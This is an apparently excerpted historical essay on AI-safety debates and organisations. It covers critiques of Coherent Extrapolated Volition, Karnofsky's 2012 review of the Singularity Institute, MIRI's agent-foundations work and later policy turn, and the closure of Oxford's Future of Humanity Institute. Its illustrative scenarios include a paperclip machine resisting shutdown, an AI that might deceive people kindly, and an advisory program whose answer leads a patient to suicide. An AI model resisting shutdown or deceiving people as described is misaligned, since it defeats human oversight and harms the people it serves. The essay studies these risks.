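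Yudkowsky also wrote that only the Singularity Institute had tried to address the danger that humanity would spend eternity wishing the programmers had chosen differently. He said everyone else proposed a few great moral principles and never asked what would happen if they were wrong. He was judging his own employer's rivals in a very small field, though Hibbard's proposed law, with human happiness as its only value, fits the description fairly well. Even if Yudkowsky was right, the institute would deserve credit only for the idea, which he had published and which a university or company with better engineers could have adopted.

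The argument also depends on trust, because even if a fair goal makes the builder's opinions matter less, the builder's competence and honesty still matter just as much. A company could announce that it was building CEV and quietly give its shareholders' wishes extra weight. Yudkowsky relied mainly on the builders' own ethics to prevent this, and under his plan the programmers would appoint the Last Judge.

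### Hibbard's technical objections

In his 2005 critique, Hibbard doubted that the AI would ever reach an answer. He argued that any prediction of what people would want is a range of possible futures with different probabilities, and that there may be no single set of wishes that holds across the whole range. Since physicists have not settled the laws of nature, he found it hard to imagine that even a very powerful machine could make the predictions converge.

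Yudkowsky had anticipated this objection in the 2004 essay, writing that the AI must not force people's wishes to agree and that "humanity wants nothing in particular" is a possible result. He still expected some agreement, because many quarrels rest on factual mistakes that people would drop if they "knew more". He also argued that mutual hatreds cancel out, while goodwill towards everyone, such as Gandhi's or Martin Luther King's, adds up. LessWrong's wiki entry on CEV quotes his explanation that "coherent" only specifies which wishes the AI should act on, and doesn't mean that all of them will fit together. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) likewise rejects the idea that everyone would have to agree about everything. It compares the process to the philosopher John Rawls's "reflective equilibrium", in which people adjust their principles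 and judgements until the two fit.

Some researchers reject the assumption that humanity has a hidden goal which AI must help it discover. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes this assumption as common in alignment research and treats CEV as its purest form. It reads Yudkowsky's story as showing that the fundamentalists and the atheist share a single extrapolated volition. That goes further than the 2004 text, in which they agree on a procedure but may still hope for different results. The doubt about a hidden shared goal doesn't depend on that reading, though.

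Hibbard's objection is strong against an AI that steers human affairs in detail, since small differences between possible futures can change what people end up wanting. It is weaker for broad wishes such as not dying, which people would probably have in nearly all of those futures. But broad wishes do not settle the disputes over religion, property or government that make people care who controls a superintelligence.

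Hibbard also complained that the proposal gave the young AI no values to learn by. Brains and evolution both depend heavily on reinforcement, and he doubted that a machine could become intelligent efficiently without it. The 2004 essay doesn't really answer this objection, because Yudkowsky deliberately left out the technical side. Hibbard added that prediction is part of intelligence, so any capable AI would extrapolate its values into the future. He therefore set extrapolation aside, and the rest of CEV looked to him much like his own plan to combine everyone's happiness into one value and weight the future heavily.

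Hibbard thought it inconsistent to say that an AI would mistake tiny smiling faces for happy people while expecting CEV to detect when people scream. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with him about the smiling faces. But the objection doesn't address Yudkowsky's worry about the goal that training instils. A machine might correctly distinguish drawings from people and still pursue drawings, if they satisfy the goal it acquired.

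Hibbard's remaining two objections are easier to answer. He accused Yudkowsky of assuming that history has a final state, but the essay presents CEV as a temporary arrangement that gives people time to grow up and then vote directly. He also argued that Gödel's incompleteness theorem threatened the institute's plan to prove that an AI's goal would stay fixed. The theorem shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove, but not that this particular statement is one of them. Hibbard made a stronger point when he noted that the institute had published no details of the proof.

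### Whose minds count

Yudkowsky based CEV on all living people. His later reasons appear in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital that he and others wrote around 2016 and he added to in 2023. CEV leaves out animals and relies on people who care about animals to protect them. If nearly everyone would come to care about animals on reflection, their extrapolated wishes will protect animals anyway. Even a small, determined minority could succeed, because few people would gain much by hurting animals. CEV also leaves out the dead, who can't protest. It includes small children and tribes who have never heard of AI, because Yudkowsky thought ignoring powerless living people would be worse. He also thought "everyone alive" was a simple line that rivals could agree on without bargaining.

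A commenter on the Arbital page disputed that last point. A rich person might want weight in proportion to present influence, and someone with many children might want future generations included. No choice is so obvious that people who prefer another would give theirs up. Equal weights would also take a lot of influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator. The commenter argued that the natural way to stop people from fighting over AI is to give each of them enough influence that they have no reason to fight. The loss of influence is a serious problem for CEV as a peace agreement, because the people who would lose most are the ones who could build an AI with a different goal.

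Yudkowsky later gave the contributors more power. In the entry, he returns to the selfish majority, now imagining that 90 percent of people would happily create artificial minds and hurt them. He suggests that the AI first extrapolate everyone's wishes, and then only those of the project's contributors, weighted by how much each contributed. The AI would use the second extrapolation to approve or reject the first result, but not to edit it. If it rejects the result, it tries again without the parts of people that would act with no concern for others if they had the power. If the new result fails the same check, the AI shuts down.

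This is a reasonable guard against disaster, but it gives the builders and funders a veto that other people lack, whereas the 2004 proposal gave the programmers no larger vote than anyone else. It therefore matters a good deal who the builders and funders are.

The method of combining wishes can go wrong as well. One option is to let people's wishes bargain, with a simple rule for what happens if they reach no deal: a lottery picks one person, who decides everything. In 2023 Yudkowsky credited Thomas Cederborg with finding a fatal flaw in this. Suppose that 1 percent of people truly want everyone else to suffer, and that the hell they would create is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. For the other 99 percent, the lottery is then worth

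0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

That is slightly worse than nothing, so they would do better to hand over all the world's resources in exchange for not being hurt. Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to avoid the rule. He added that anyone who could not reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, was unfit to implement CEV.

### Computing and checking the answer

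No one knows how to carry out the extrapolation. Yudkowsky imagined a detailed model of each person's mind, but said that writing it as an ordinary program was "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless," so an AI would have to learn the task. Approximations might be enough, because a whole population can be easier to predict than one person. In his example, the AI is 99 percent confident that between 78 and 82 percent of people would agree with a proposal. He also worried that a sufficiently accurate model of a person might itself be a person. Banning such models could bias the result of the extrapolation, especially about which simulations are conscious.

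Present-day methods face a smaller version of the same difficulty. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* points out that human behaviour is incomplete evidence of what people intend or value, and that the target may change over time. It proposes stating what a system is supposed to be aligned with, so that others can test whether it is. CEV is hard to test in this way because nobody has an independently known right answer to compare its result with.

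Whether the builders should check the result is a further problem, which the Arbital entry illustrates with ancient Greeks who build a CEV machine. If they inspect its answer, they may be horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle and overrule it, but if they refuse on principle to look, a bug may turn the world into paperclips. The entry suggests letting one volunteer see the answer and say only yes or no, perhaps in a room with explosives that go off if the volunteer says no, so that the programmers learn nothing they could use to adjust the answer. This would prevent the builders from meddling, but the rest of the world would have to rely on one person's judgement.

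By then Yudkowsky no longer wanted CEV to be the goal of the first superintelligence, because he considered it too complicated to get right on the first attempt. He thought the first AI should carry out a limited task that removes the immediate danger, and that everyone inside a project might agree to try CEV with the second. People could settle on that goal in advance and set up checks to make sure the eventual builders kept to it. This would give outsiders a much larger role than they had in 2004, though the entry does not specify who would run the checks.

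### Later versions and replacements

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2010), Tarleton presented the idea to researchers in machine ethics, the study of how to make machines behave well. He contrasted it with programming a particular moral theory into a machine, which would raise many philosophical problems and immediate ethical ones. He also described parts of CEV that were still underspecified. In a later institute paper, Muehlhauser and Helm drew on psychology and neuroscience to reach a similar position. Because human values are complex and hard to specify, they recommended starting from theories of what people would prefer under ideal conditions.

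In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom discussed CEV as a form of indirect normativity, in which the designers specify a method for finding the right goal and leave the AI to find it. This only partly removes the choice of goal from the builders, because someone still has to specify the method.

More recent work tends to keep the aim of looking past people's immediate wishes but give up on calculating a final answer. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) proposes Moral Graph Elicitation, a method that gathers values from people and combines them into a target for training AI that others can audit. Because the method asks real people, it cannot correct every error that CEV was supposed to correct, but a regulator or a university could examine the result without trusting the company that used it.

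*time to think about asi constitutions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that CEV is ambiguous about implementation and might produce values that seem alien or undesirable to people today. Yudkowsky would have accepted the second point, since he thought any better future was bound to shock us. But we may be unable to tell whether a future shocks us because it is better or because the machine failed.

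*Position* (2026) deals with this by limiting what even idealised humanity may choose. An AI must be accurate, competent and honest, and must follow predictable rules, because almost any set of goals needs these to succeed. A CEV machine would deceive us if it concluded that wiser people would approve of a kindly deception, but an AI under these limits would not. Outsiders can check accuracy and competence today. Yudkowsky's old objection still has some force, though, because whoever writes the limits may get one wrong, and extrapolated humanity could not remove it.

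*Positive Alignment* (2026) names CEV as a forerunner but does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. It also drops the idea of a single superintelligence shaping the future, and plans for many actors who build and use AI for different human purposes. On that view, no builder gets to choose a starting procedure for everyone, but each can still build systems that serve people badly, so the public has to watch every builder.

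## GiveWell's 2012 criticism and the later course of MIRI

By 2012 the Singularity Institute had spent twelve years asking donors to trust it with a problem that few of them could judge. People repeatedly asked the charity evaluator GiveWell about the institute. In a June 2010 post (GiveWell 2010), GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed at them, but that he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors.

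Karnofsky kept looking into the institute. He debated it with Jaan Tallinn, one of its donors, in an exchange that GiveWell (2011) put online, and read most of what Yudkowsky had written for LessWrong. In May 2012 Karnofsky (2012) published his conclusions on LessWrong as *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. He argued that donors would probably help the institute's mission more by withholding money than by giving it. The people who read his draft, without necessarily agreeing with it, included Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Cari Tuna, who later funded Open Philanthropy with her husband, Dustin Moskovitz.

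### Karnofsky's objections to the theory

Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that the institute had built a superintelligence and written what looked like an airtight proof that its goals were Friendly, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the proof. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 percent, because complex plans usually fail unless people can try them, see what goes wrong and adjust. He quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, who compared the problem to cryptography, where experts prove that a code is secure and then someone finds a mistake in the proof or in its definition of "secure". Cryptographers have had decades to learn from such mistakes, a chance the builders of a superintelligence might not get because their first mistake could kill them.

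Karnofsky thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. A tool calculates which action scores highest on some measure, given the data it has, and reports the result without acting on it. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and shows the best one to the driver, who can ignore it. An agent would make the same calculation and then drive the car. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave the action out. Karnofsky pointed out that nearly all existing software could run this way, and he expected the same of superintelligent software. People could then use the tool to help design a safe agent and test their ideas as they went.

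Some of the institute's supporters had told Karnofsky that somebody would build an agent anyway, to gain power over rivals. He answered that such a person would already be ignoring ordinary caution and would probably ignore a theory of Friendliness too. He thought security measures to stop reckless builders made more sense than better theory.

He also doubted that the theory would fit whatever AI people eventually built. The institute expected a sudden jump to a machine that exceeds humans at everything. He thought that if specialised programs improved one field at a time, the world might change so much that earlier work on Friendliness became useless, and he compared some of that work to designing Facebook before the internet existed. He thought it more than 90 percent likely that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant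 or unimportant. Both of his 90 percent figures were personal judgements, not calculations. He expected the institute's work to have no effect, but thought that if it did have one, it would increase the danger by encouraging people to build agents.

### His doubts about the organisation

Karnofsky found no sign that the institute's staff were well suited to their task, which was to develop a theory of Friendliness before anyone else built advanced AI. They had published little for a group of their size and seemed to spend most of their time on blog posts and rationality training. Supporters had named Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as impressive backers, but Karnofsky could find no public statement in which either man agreed with the institute's specific views, and their talks at the Singularity Summits suggested to him that they disagreed.

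The 2009 theft also bothered him, since the contractor had taken more than a fifth of that year's $541,080 budget. But he complained mainly that the institute avoided tests of its ability. A charity with a distant goal can go on for years without learning whether it is any good, while a business finds out fairly quickly whether customers want its product. He suggested that the institute could seek endorsements from respected experts or invent something useful enough to sell. He thought its staff and supporters tended instead to blame other people's poorer reasoning when those people rejected their arguments.

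Some MIRI supporters told Karnofsky that even a tiny chance of saving the world justified a donation. He rejected this argument, and noted that Yudkowsky did too.

### The replies from Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky

Before the post appeared, Luke Muehlhauser, who had recently become the institute's executive director, conceded that the complaints were generally either correct, especially about past competence, or mistaken in ways that the institute had never clearly explained in writing. He was blunter in the comments. He wrote that for eleven years the institute had neglected basics such as a donor database, a strategic plan and expense tracking, all of which he said came straight from the book *Nonprofits for Dummies*. When he phoned the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He blamed many of these failures on "a gap in general rationality",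 a subject the institute taught, rather than on a lack of money.

Karnofsky had offered to read up to 50,000 words of official response. In *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser (2012) approved three texts totaling 13,940 words. In them he explained that the institute had concentrated on building a movement because a research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians, and it had neither. He admitted that the institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements. When a reader asked in the comments whether an outside accountant had audited the books, Muehlhauser said not yet, and that he was hiring a bookkeeper to prepare them for an audit.

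On tools, Yudkowsky argued that "just make suggestions" is easy to say in English but hard to turn into a safe program. A full explanation of a move by the chess computer Deep Blue would be a tree of billions of positions, which no human could read. A useful advisory program must therefore select what to tell people, and its designers must specify what makes a good selection. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a LessWrong reader in which a patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program predicts that he will kill himself if told, accurately, that he will soon die of it. His suicide would remove the disease at no cost, so the program tells him, and he dies even though it has only given him information.

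Yudkowsky thought a safe tool would require nearly the same experts as a safe agent. He also denied that software naturally takes the form of advice, because cars change their fuel mix without the driver's approval and trading programs buy and sell shares in microseconds. Muehlhauser added that agents would be more powerful than tools and therefore more tempting to build, so even if six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh might not be.

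Karnofsky was not persuaded. He replied that even if tools turned out to be unsafe, other approaches might be safer than the institute's. He also noticed that both men had defended the institute by describing its mission more broadly, as reducing the risks of AI by whatever means worked. He thought a broader mission called for stronger evidence of general competence, because donors would have fewer specific results to judge the institute by.

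Each side was partly right about the AI that followed. The chatbots that became popular after 2022 mostly answered questions and left people to act on the answers, as Karnofsky had expected. But companies then let the chatbots run programs and use websites, for the commercial reasons Muehlhauser had given.

### What Karnofsky changed his mind about

Four years later, in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) withdrew part of the reasoning behind his criticism. He had assumed that AI experts ignored the problem for good reasons, one of which he thought might be the difference between tools and agents. After getting to know more of these experts and seeing how they received Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he concluded that they had not studied the question and that no established field had the relevant expertise. Much of the attention the question did receive came from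 people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources.

He had also become less strict about feedback. He still preferred projects that can try something, see the result and adjust, but he had found many cases in the history of philanthropy in which people achieved a great deal mainly by thinking carefully. The essay made him an advocate of funding work on AI risk, but it did not endorse or mention the institute.

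### Agent foundations and the problem of the trusted successor

The institute took the name MIRI in January 2013 and turned to mathematics. That October, Karnofsky questioned Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky again. According to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky's next task was to describe open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps on Facebook, while others ran workshops for people who might help solve them. These problems grew into MIRI's 2014 research agenda and became known as agent foundations. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) describes the main theme of this work as the search for a theory of reasoning systems that are part of the world they reason about, are smaller than that world, and have to think about themselves.

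One of these problems concerns an AI that designs its own replacement. Suppose program A runs a dam and acts only after it has proved, from a fixed list of axioms, that the action is safe. It considers handing over to a faster program, B, which follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. A can't check all of B's future actions in advance, because the point of building B is that it will find actions A has not thought of. A therefore needs a general argument:

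1. B will act only if the axioms prove that the action is safe.
2. If the axioms prove that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore everything B does will be safe.

The second line looks harmless, because A already relies on those axioms itself. But in 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem that gets in the way. Write T for the axioms and □P for the statement "T proves P". Löb's theorem is that

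if T proves (□P → P), then T proves P.

In words, the axioms can prove "if the axioms prove P, then P is true" only when they already prove P. Suppose P is the statement that opening the main gate is safe, when in fact it would flood the valley. To trust B in general, A must be able to prove that if the axioms prove the gate is safe to open, then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, A could then prove that the gate is safe to open, and its own rule would allow it to flood the valley. If A could prove "if the axioms prove P, then P is true" for every statement P, it could prove that 0 = 1.

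One repair is to give A an extra axiom, which states that B's axioms are reliable. A can then trust B, but B lacks the extra axiom and cannot trust a successor as strong as itself. If A starts with a stack of ten such axioms, it can approve ten generations, each weaker than the last, so the repair is of little use to a machine that is supposed to improve itself indefinitely. Hibbard had raised Gödel's incompleteness theorem against the institute in 2005. Löb's theorem is closely related to it, so he had come near to a real difficulty.

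People trust colleagues who reason as well as they do, partly because they don't demand certainty. Some of MIRI's work therefore replaced proofs with probabilities. Its best-known result, logical induction, assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. Soares thought it gave a clue to why mathematicians find it natural to call an unproved claim "probably" true. In 2018 he wrote that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the successor problem, and that a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually".

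The obvious criticism is that modern AI systems do not work from axioms. Developers train them by gradient descent, adjusting millions or billions of numbers a little at a time to improve performance on examples. Such a system never proves that its actions are safe, so Löb's theorem does not directly stop it from building a successor. Soares defended the work as "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense, and said it had never been meant as a blueprint. For example, the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about infinity, and any student can now avoid their mistakes because later mathematicians found better concepts. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a group is making this kind of progress. Soares acknowledged that the evidence for it was mostly abstract argument, with only weak support from working demonstrations.

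### Open Philanthropy's grants and what its reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell and which Karnofsky led, made its first general grant to MIRI in 2016, for $500,000. It followed with $3.75 million over three years in 2017, about $2.65 million over two years in 2019 and $7.7 million over two years in 2020, bringing the total to roughly $14.6 million. By then Muehlhauser had left MIRI to work for GiveWell, and Nate Soares had replaced him as executive director.

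The first grant was modest because Open Philanthropy had strong reservations about the research. After its technical advisers and several outside academics reviewed some of MIRI's papers, Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that agent foundations was less promising than other safety research it could support. It compared the reviewed work to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It gave the money anyway, partly because MIRI had helped draw attention to a neglected problem. The larger 2017 grant followed a very favourable review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher whom Open Philanthropy considered outstanding.

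The reviewers' doubts fit Karnofsky's 2012 complaint about output better than they fit his theoretical objections. One good review shows that MIRI could produce work that impressed a strong researcher outside its circle, though not that agent foundations will make AI safer.

### The decision to keep results private

In 2017 MIRI began a second line of research, and in 2018 it announced that it would keep new results private unless it had a particular reason to publish them. Soares described the research only in outline. MIRI wanted to find an alternative to gradient descent that would produce AI whose reasoning people could understand from the start. Its engineers were writing software to test their ideas, much of it in the programming language Haskell. The new methods did not have to match the speed or efficiency of ordinary machine learning, and Soares said they would not be classifying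 images any time soon.

MIRI feared that a real insight into how minds work could help careless developers build a dangerous AI sooner. Even before the nondisclosure policy, its staff had worried about whether logical induction was safe to release, though it had no practical engineering use. MIRI also wanted its researchers to think freely, without having to decide whether each idea was safe to share or spend time making it presentable.

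Secrecy had a major drawback, however, because outsiders could not test MIRI's newest research at all, and Karnofsky had already criticised the institute for avoiding tests. Donors still supported MIRI, but less enthusiastically than in the previous year. The 2017 fundraiser had passed its highest target (MIRI 2017), while the 2018 one raised $946,981 from 345 donors and fell short of its $1.2 million second target (MIRI 2018). MIRI had planned to hire ten researchers in 2018 and 2019, but its 2018 fundraising post reported only two hires so far.

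In December 2020, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He was not sure why, and neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that the organisation was scaling the research back and looking for new approaches. Work on agent foundations continued, and its team stayed the same size over the next two years. Of its public work from 2020, MIRI found Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian Frames and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's Infra-Bayesianism the most interesting.

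MIRI deserves credit for admitting the failure when few outsiders could have found out. But it had withheld the technical details, so other researchers could learn little from the failure and might try the same approach without knowing where it had gone wrong. Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to MIRI in the same year as the admission.

### From alignment research to a campaign against superintelligence

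After two years of looking for a better plan, MIRI decided that nobody was likely to solve alignment in time. MIRI (2024) said in a January strategy update that it would now put policy and public communication ahead of research. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understood how to make it safe. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, gave two main reasons for the change. Alignment research had moved too slowly, at MIRI and everywhere else, and after ChatGPT's release politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. He thought the new plan was very unlikely to succeed, but still more likely to succeed than any other plan he knew of.

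Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed in a footnote to the same update. She thought research was what MIRI did best in the longer run, and that regulators needed technical work on safety standards more than the public needed philosophical arguments. A reader objected that perhaps only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein showed that their concepts were wrong, so slow progress by a few people with similar assumptions is weak evidence that a problem is hopeless. This is a good argument for continuing some research, but not for expecting a breakthrough before companies build the machine.

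The new policy also reversed the institute's earlier view of government. In the discussion of his 2012 reply, Muehlhauser had said that nobody could enforce a worldwide ban on AI research, because it needs only "a few computers" and an inspector can't easily tell dangerous code from harmless code. Training a frontier model now takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which are easier to find. MIRI's governance team studies how to monitor these chips and has drafted an international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence. Hibbard's 2003 draft law had also proposed chip inspections. MIRI now holds a view close to Karnofsky's 2012 suggestion that stopping reckless builders matters more than giving them a better theory.

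In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, every person on Earth will die, and that governments can still prevent this. MIRI (2025) reported that the book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list and drew praise from Yoshua Bengio, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the political strategist Steve Bannon. Some journalists recommended it strongly and others dismissed it. MIRI also said that several members of the US Congress had told it that the book influenced their thinking. These are MIRI's own reports, and it conceded that it was too early to judge the book's effect confidently. So far no government has agreed to the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares demand.

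### MIRI's finances to 2026

MIRI (2024) reported spending between $5.4 million (in 2022) and $7.7 million (in 2020) a year from 2019 to 2023. It expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024 and end the year with $16 million in reserve. In 2025, MIRI spent about $7.1 million, roughly thirteen times its 2009 budget.

The change of strategy made MIRI's income less certain, because donors who had funded mathematics might not want to fund a political campaign. In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years and asked for $6 million. A reader commenting on its fundraising post on the Effective Altruism Forum (2025) pressed MIRI to explain why a rational donor should choose it over other organisations working on the problem. The fundraiser brought in $3.4 million, a little over half of the target. About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million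 in matching funds. More than half of the donors were new, though returning donors gave 62 percent of the $1.8 million.

Two much larger gifts in early 2026 then removed the shortfall. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune had also paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants. MIRI said it had roughly tripled its reserves.

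### How much of this is true of charities in general

Any charity can last a long time without showing that its work is good, because its donors are not the people it is supposed to help. The institute neglected ordinary management for eleven years and kept its donors. Karnofsky's review was a useful check, but he did it because donors asked him to, and nothing obliged the institute to answer or other charities to accept similar scrutiny. Charities also commonly depend on a few rich people. Moskovitz gave about 61 percent of the $16.3 million that MIRI received from the fundraiser and the two later gifts. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, a 2012 discussion of Karnofsky's post, a commenter who had worked with Wikipedia's parent organisation recommended many small donations, so that no large donor could gain too much influence. MIRI's small donors alone could not have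 covered its 2025 spending.

Charities are also freer to change course, and MIRI has used that freedom more than most. It abandoned its main research programme, said publicly that it had failed, and then campaigned against the technology its founders had set out to build. A company that makes its money from advanced AI would find it very hard to tell customers and investors that AI progress should stop. But American tax law limits this freedom somewhat. Bourgon noted that MIRI's charitable status restricts its policy work, so it relies partly on organisations that can campaign more openly.

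Much of the rest was particular to MIRI. Its leaders chose to look privately for an alternative to the methods that every large AI company was using, whereas a charity can also study existing models and publish everything it finds. Universities and companies have not solved the alignment of superintelligence either. For both reasons, the failure of the 2017 programme is weak evidence against charities doing alignment research. The secrecy is a better reason for caution, because donors had to decide whether to keep funding work they could not see.

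## Two university centres: Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Berkeley's CHAI

Like MIRI, university centres need donors, but they also depend on their universities. Oxford closed its Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2024, after more than 18 years. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which opened at Berkeley in 2016, is still running.

### A three-year project at Oxford

By 2001 the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom was writing about existential risks, dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. Few funders would have paid for an institute to study them. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), the institute's own final report, explains that academic funders prefer subjects with prestige and an obvious home in some discipline, and FHI's subject had neither. Anders Sandberg, who wrote the report, was one of Bostrom's first hires.

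The money came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who thought this century would make or break humanity. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024), Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in the university's history. A small part of it funded Bostrom and a few researchers for three years. FHI was based in the Faculty of Philosophy.

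Bostrom tried to protect his staff from the usual academic demands. They did not have to teach, and he gradually put less pressure on them to publish in journals. In the early years, though, FHI had too little unrestricted money to work only on what it thought important. It took part in a European Union project on the ethics of human enhancement, and later the insurer Amlin paid it £0.9 million to study whether insurers that rely on the same catastrophe models might fail together. One member complained online that chasing such grants forced the institute to do less relevant work, which could put off private donors whose money might have made the grants unnecessary.

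Up to 2016, about 60 percent of FHI's funding came from the Oxford Martin School, and Amlin and private donors supplied about 20 percent each. Open Philanthropy then gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 grant alone was roughly three times FHI's total funding up to 2016. FHI grew to around 40 staff just before the pandemic.

### What "Superintelligence" changed

In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risks. The chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*, published in 2014. FHI circulated an early manuscript at a conference in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind spoke.

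Two ideas that FHI had helped to formalise show why Bostrom was worried. According to the orthogonality thesis, a machine can be highly intelligent and still have almost any goal, so intelligence alone will not make it kind. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, very different goals lead to some of the same intermediate steps. In a story Bostrom told in 2003, a superintelligent machine's only goal is to make paperclips. It has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because being switched off would mean fewer paperclips, even though it does not value survival for its own sake.

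Readers of Yudkowsky already knew much of this, but Bostrom reached people whom the Singularity Institute had not. The book was a *New York Times* bestseller, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates publicly praised it. Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI the following year, wrote that he had seen nothing better on the subject. Bostrom also addressed a UN committee in October 2015. Musk donated £1 million to FHI that year, according to *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, a report in the student newspaper Cherwell. The European Research Council awarded the institute €2 million for work on decisions under extreme uncertainty.

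The book's effect is hard to separate from that of its timing. Machine learning was improving quickly, and Russell published his own warning in the same year. But AI experts' response to the book was one reason Karnofsky changed his mind. Oxford's name probably also helped. In a 2018 poem about FHI, Bostrom joked that the university left the institute's odd interests "shielded from ridicule".

AI researchers still doubted that AI safety involved any real science, so FHI's staff began publishing at AI conferences. Jan Leike, who spent time at FHI, later helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. Owain Evans and two younger researchers helped build a test of models' truthfulness that major developers still used in 2024. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between AI projects and found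 that a winner-takes-all prize can push competitors to hurry and neglect safety.

### Two accounts of the closure

404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down* quoted the closing statement, in which the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in the philosophy faculty. The faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020. In late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

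Sandberg describes a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". After the funder and the university had approved one small grant, FHI's administrators had to read and write 308 emails before they could spend it. The institute found it almost impossible to make senior appointments from outside philosophy. Much of the £13.3 million remained unspent because the faculty had limited capacity to hire and then stopped hiring altogether. In 2020 one researcher, Jan Kulveit, was offered philanthropic money to extend his COVID-19 forecasts to the whole world. The university could not easily accept a grant that would pay outside software engineers, so the extension never happened.

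Oxford has said very little about closing FHI. In a statement that Ough prints in full, it says it regularly considers the best structures for its research and decided to close the institute after doing so. It also recognises FHI's "important contribution to this emerging field" and expects researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work. A spokesperson told Cherwell that the decision was difficult but gave no reason for it. Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the capacity to manage FHI, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

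Some former colleagues thought FHI was partly to blame for this. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked there, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Many of the offences were trivial, such as forgetting to cancel a guest's SIM card and leaving the faculty with the bill. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter criticising Bostrom for delegating badly and putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg concedes in his report that FHI put too little effort into university politics and made serious mistakes in communicating with the rest of Oxford.

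In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a racist email he had written in 1996. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, and in August told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies existential threats, objected more broadly to FHI's work, calling it "eugenics on steroids". Bostrom says the university told him that the email played no part in the closure. Its publication cannot have started FHI's troubles, since the hiring freeze had begun more than two years earlier.

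The two accounts are fairly consistent. FHI had become larger than the faculty that administered it, and most of its staff were not philosophers, so the faculty carried much of the burden for research it did not especially value. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, said the philosophers valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. Another young institute with broad interests, the Global Priorities Institute, was still in the same faculty when Ough wrote in late 2024. He described it as less zany than FHI and easier for academics to understand.

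University employment gave most of FHI's researchers little protection. Bostrom hired them on contracts of two or three years, and only about 30 percent were offered an extension. He used short contracts because Oxford made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, but they also allowed the faculty to end the institute by letting them run out. FHI's largest team, which worked on how governments and companies should manage AI, had left in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. The remaining researchers also discussed leaving, but they valued their connection with Oxford. Bostrom later wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

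### Why Russell founded a centre at Berkeley

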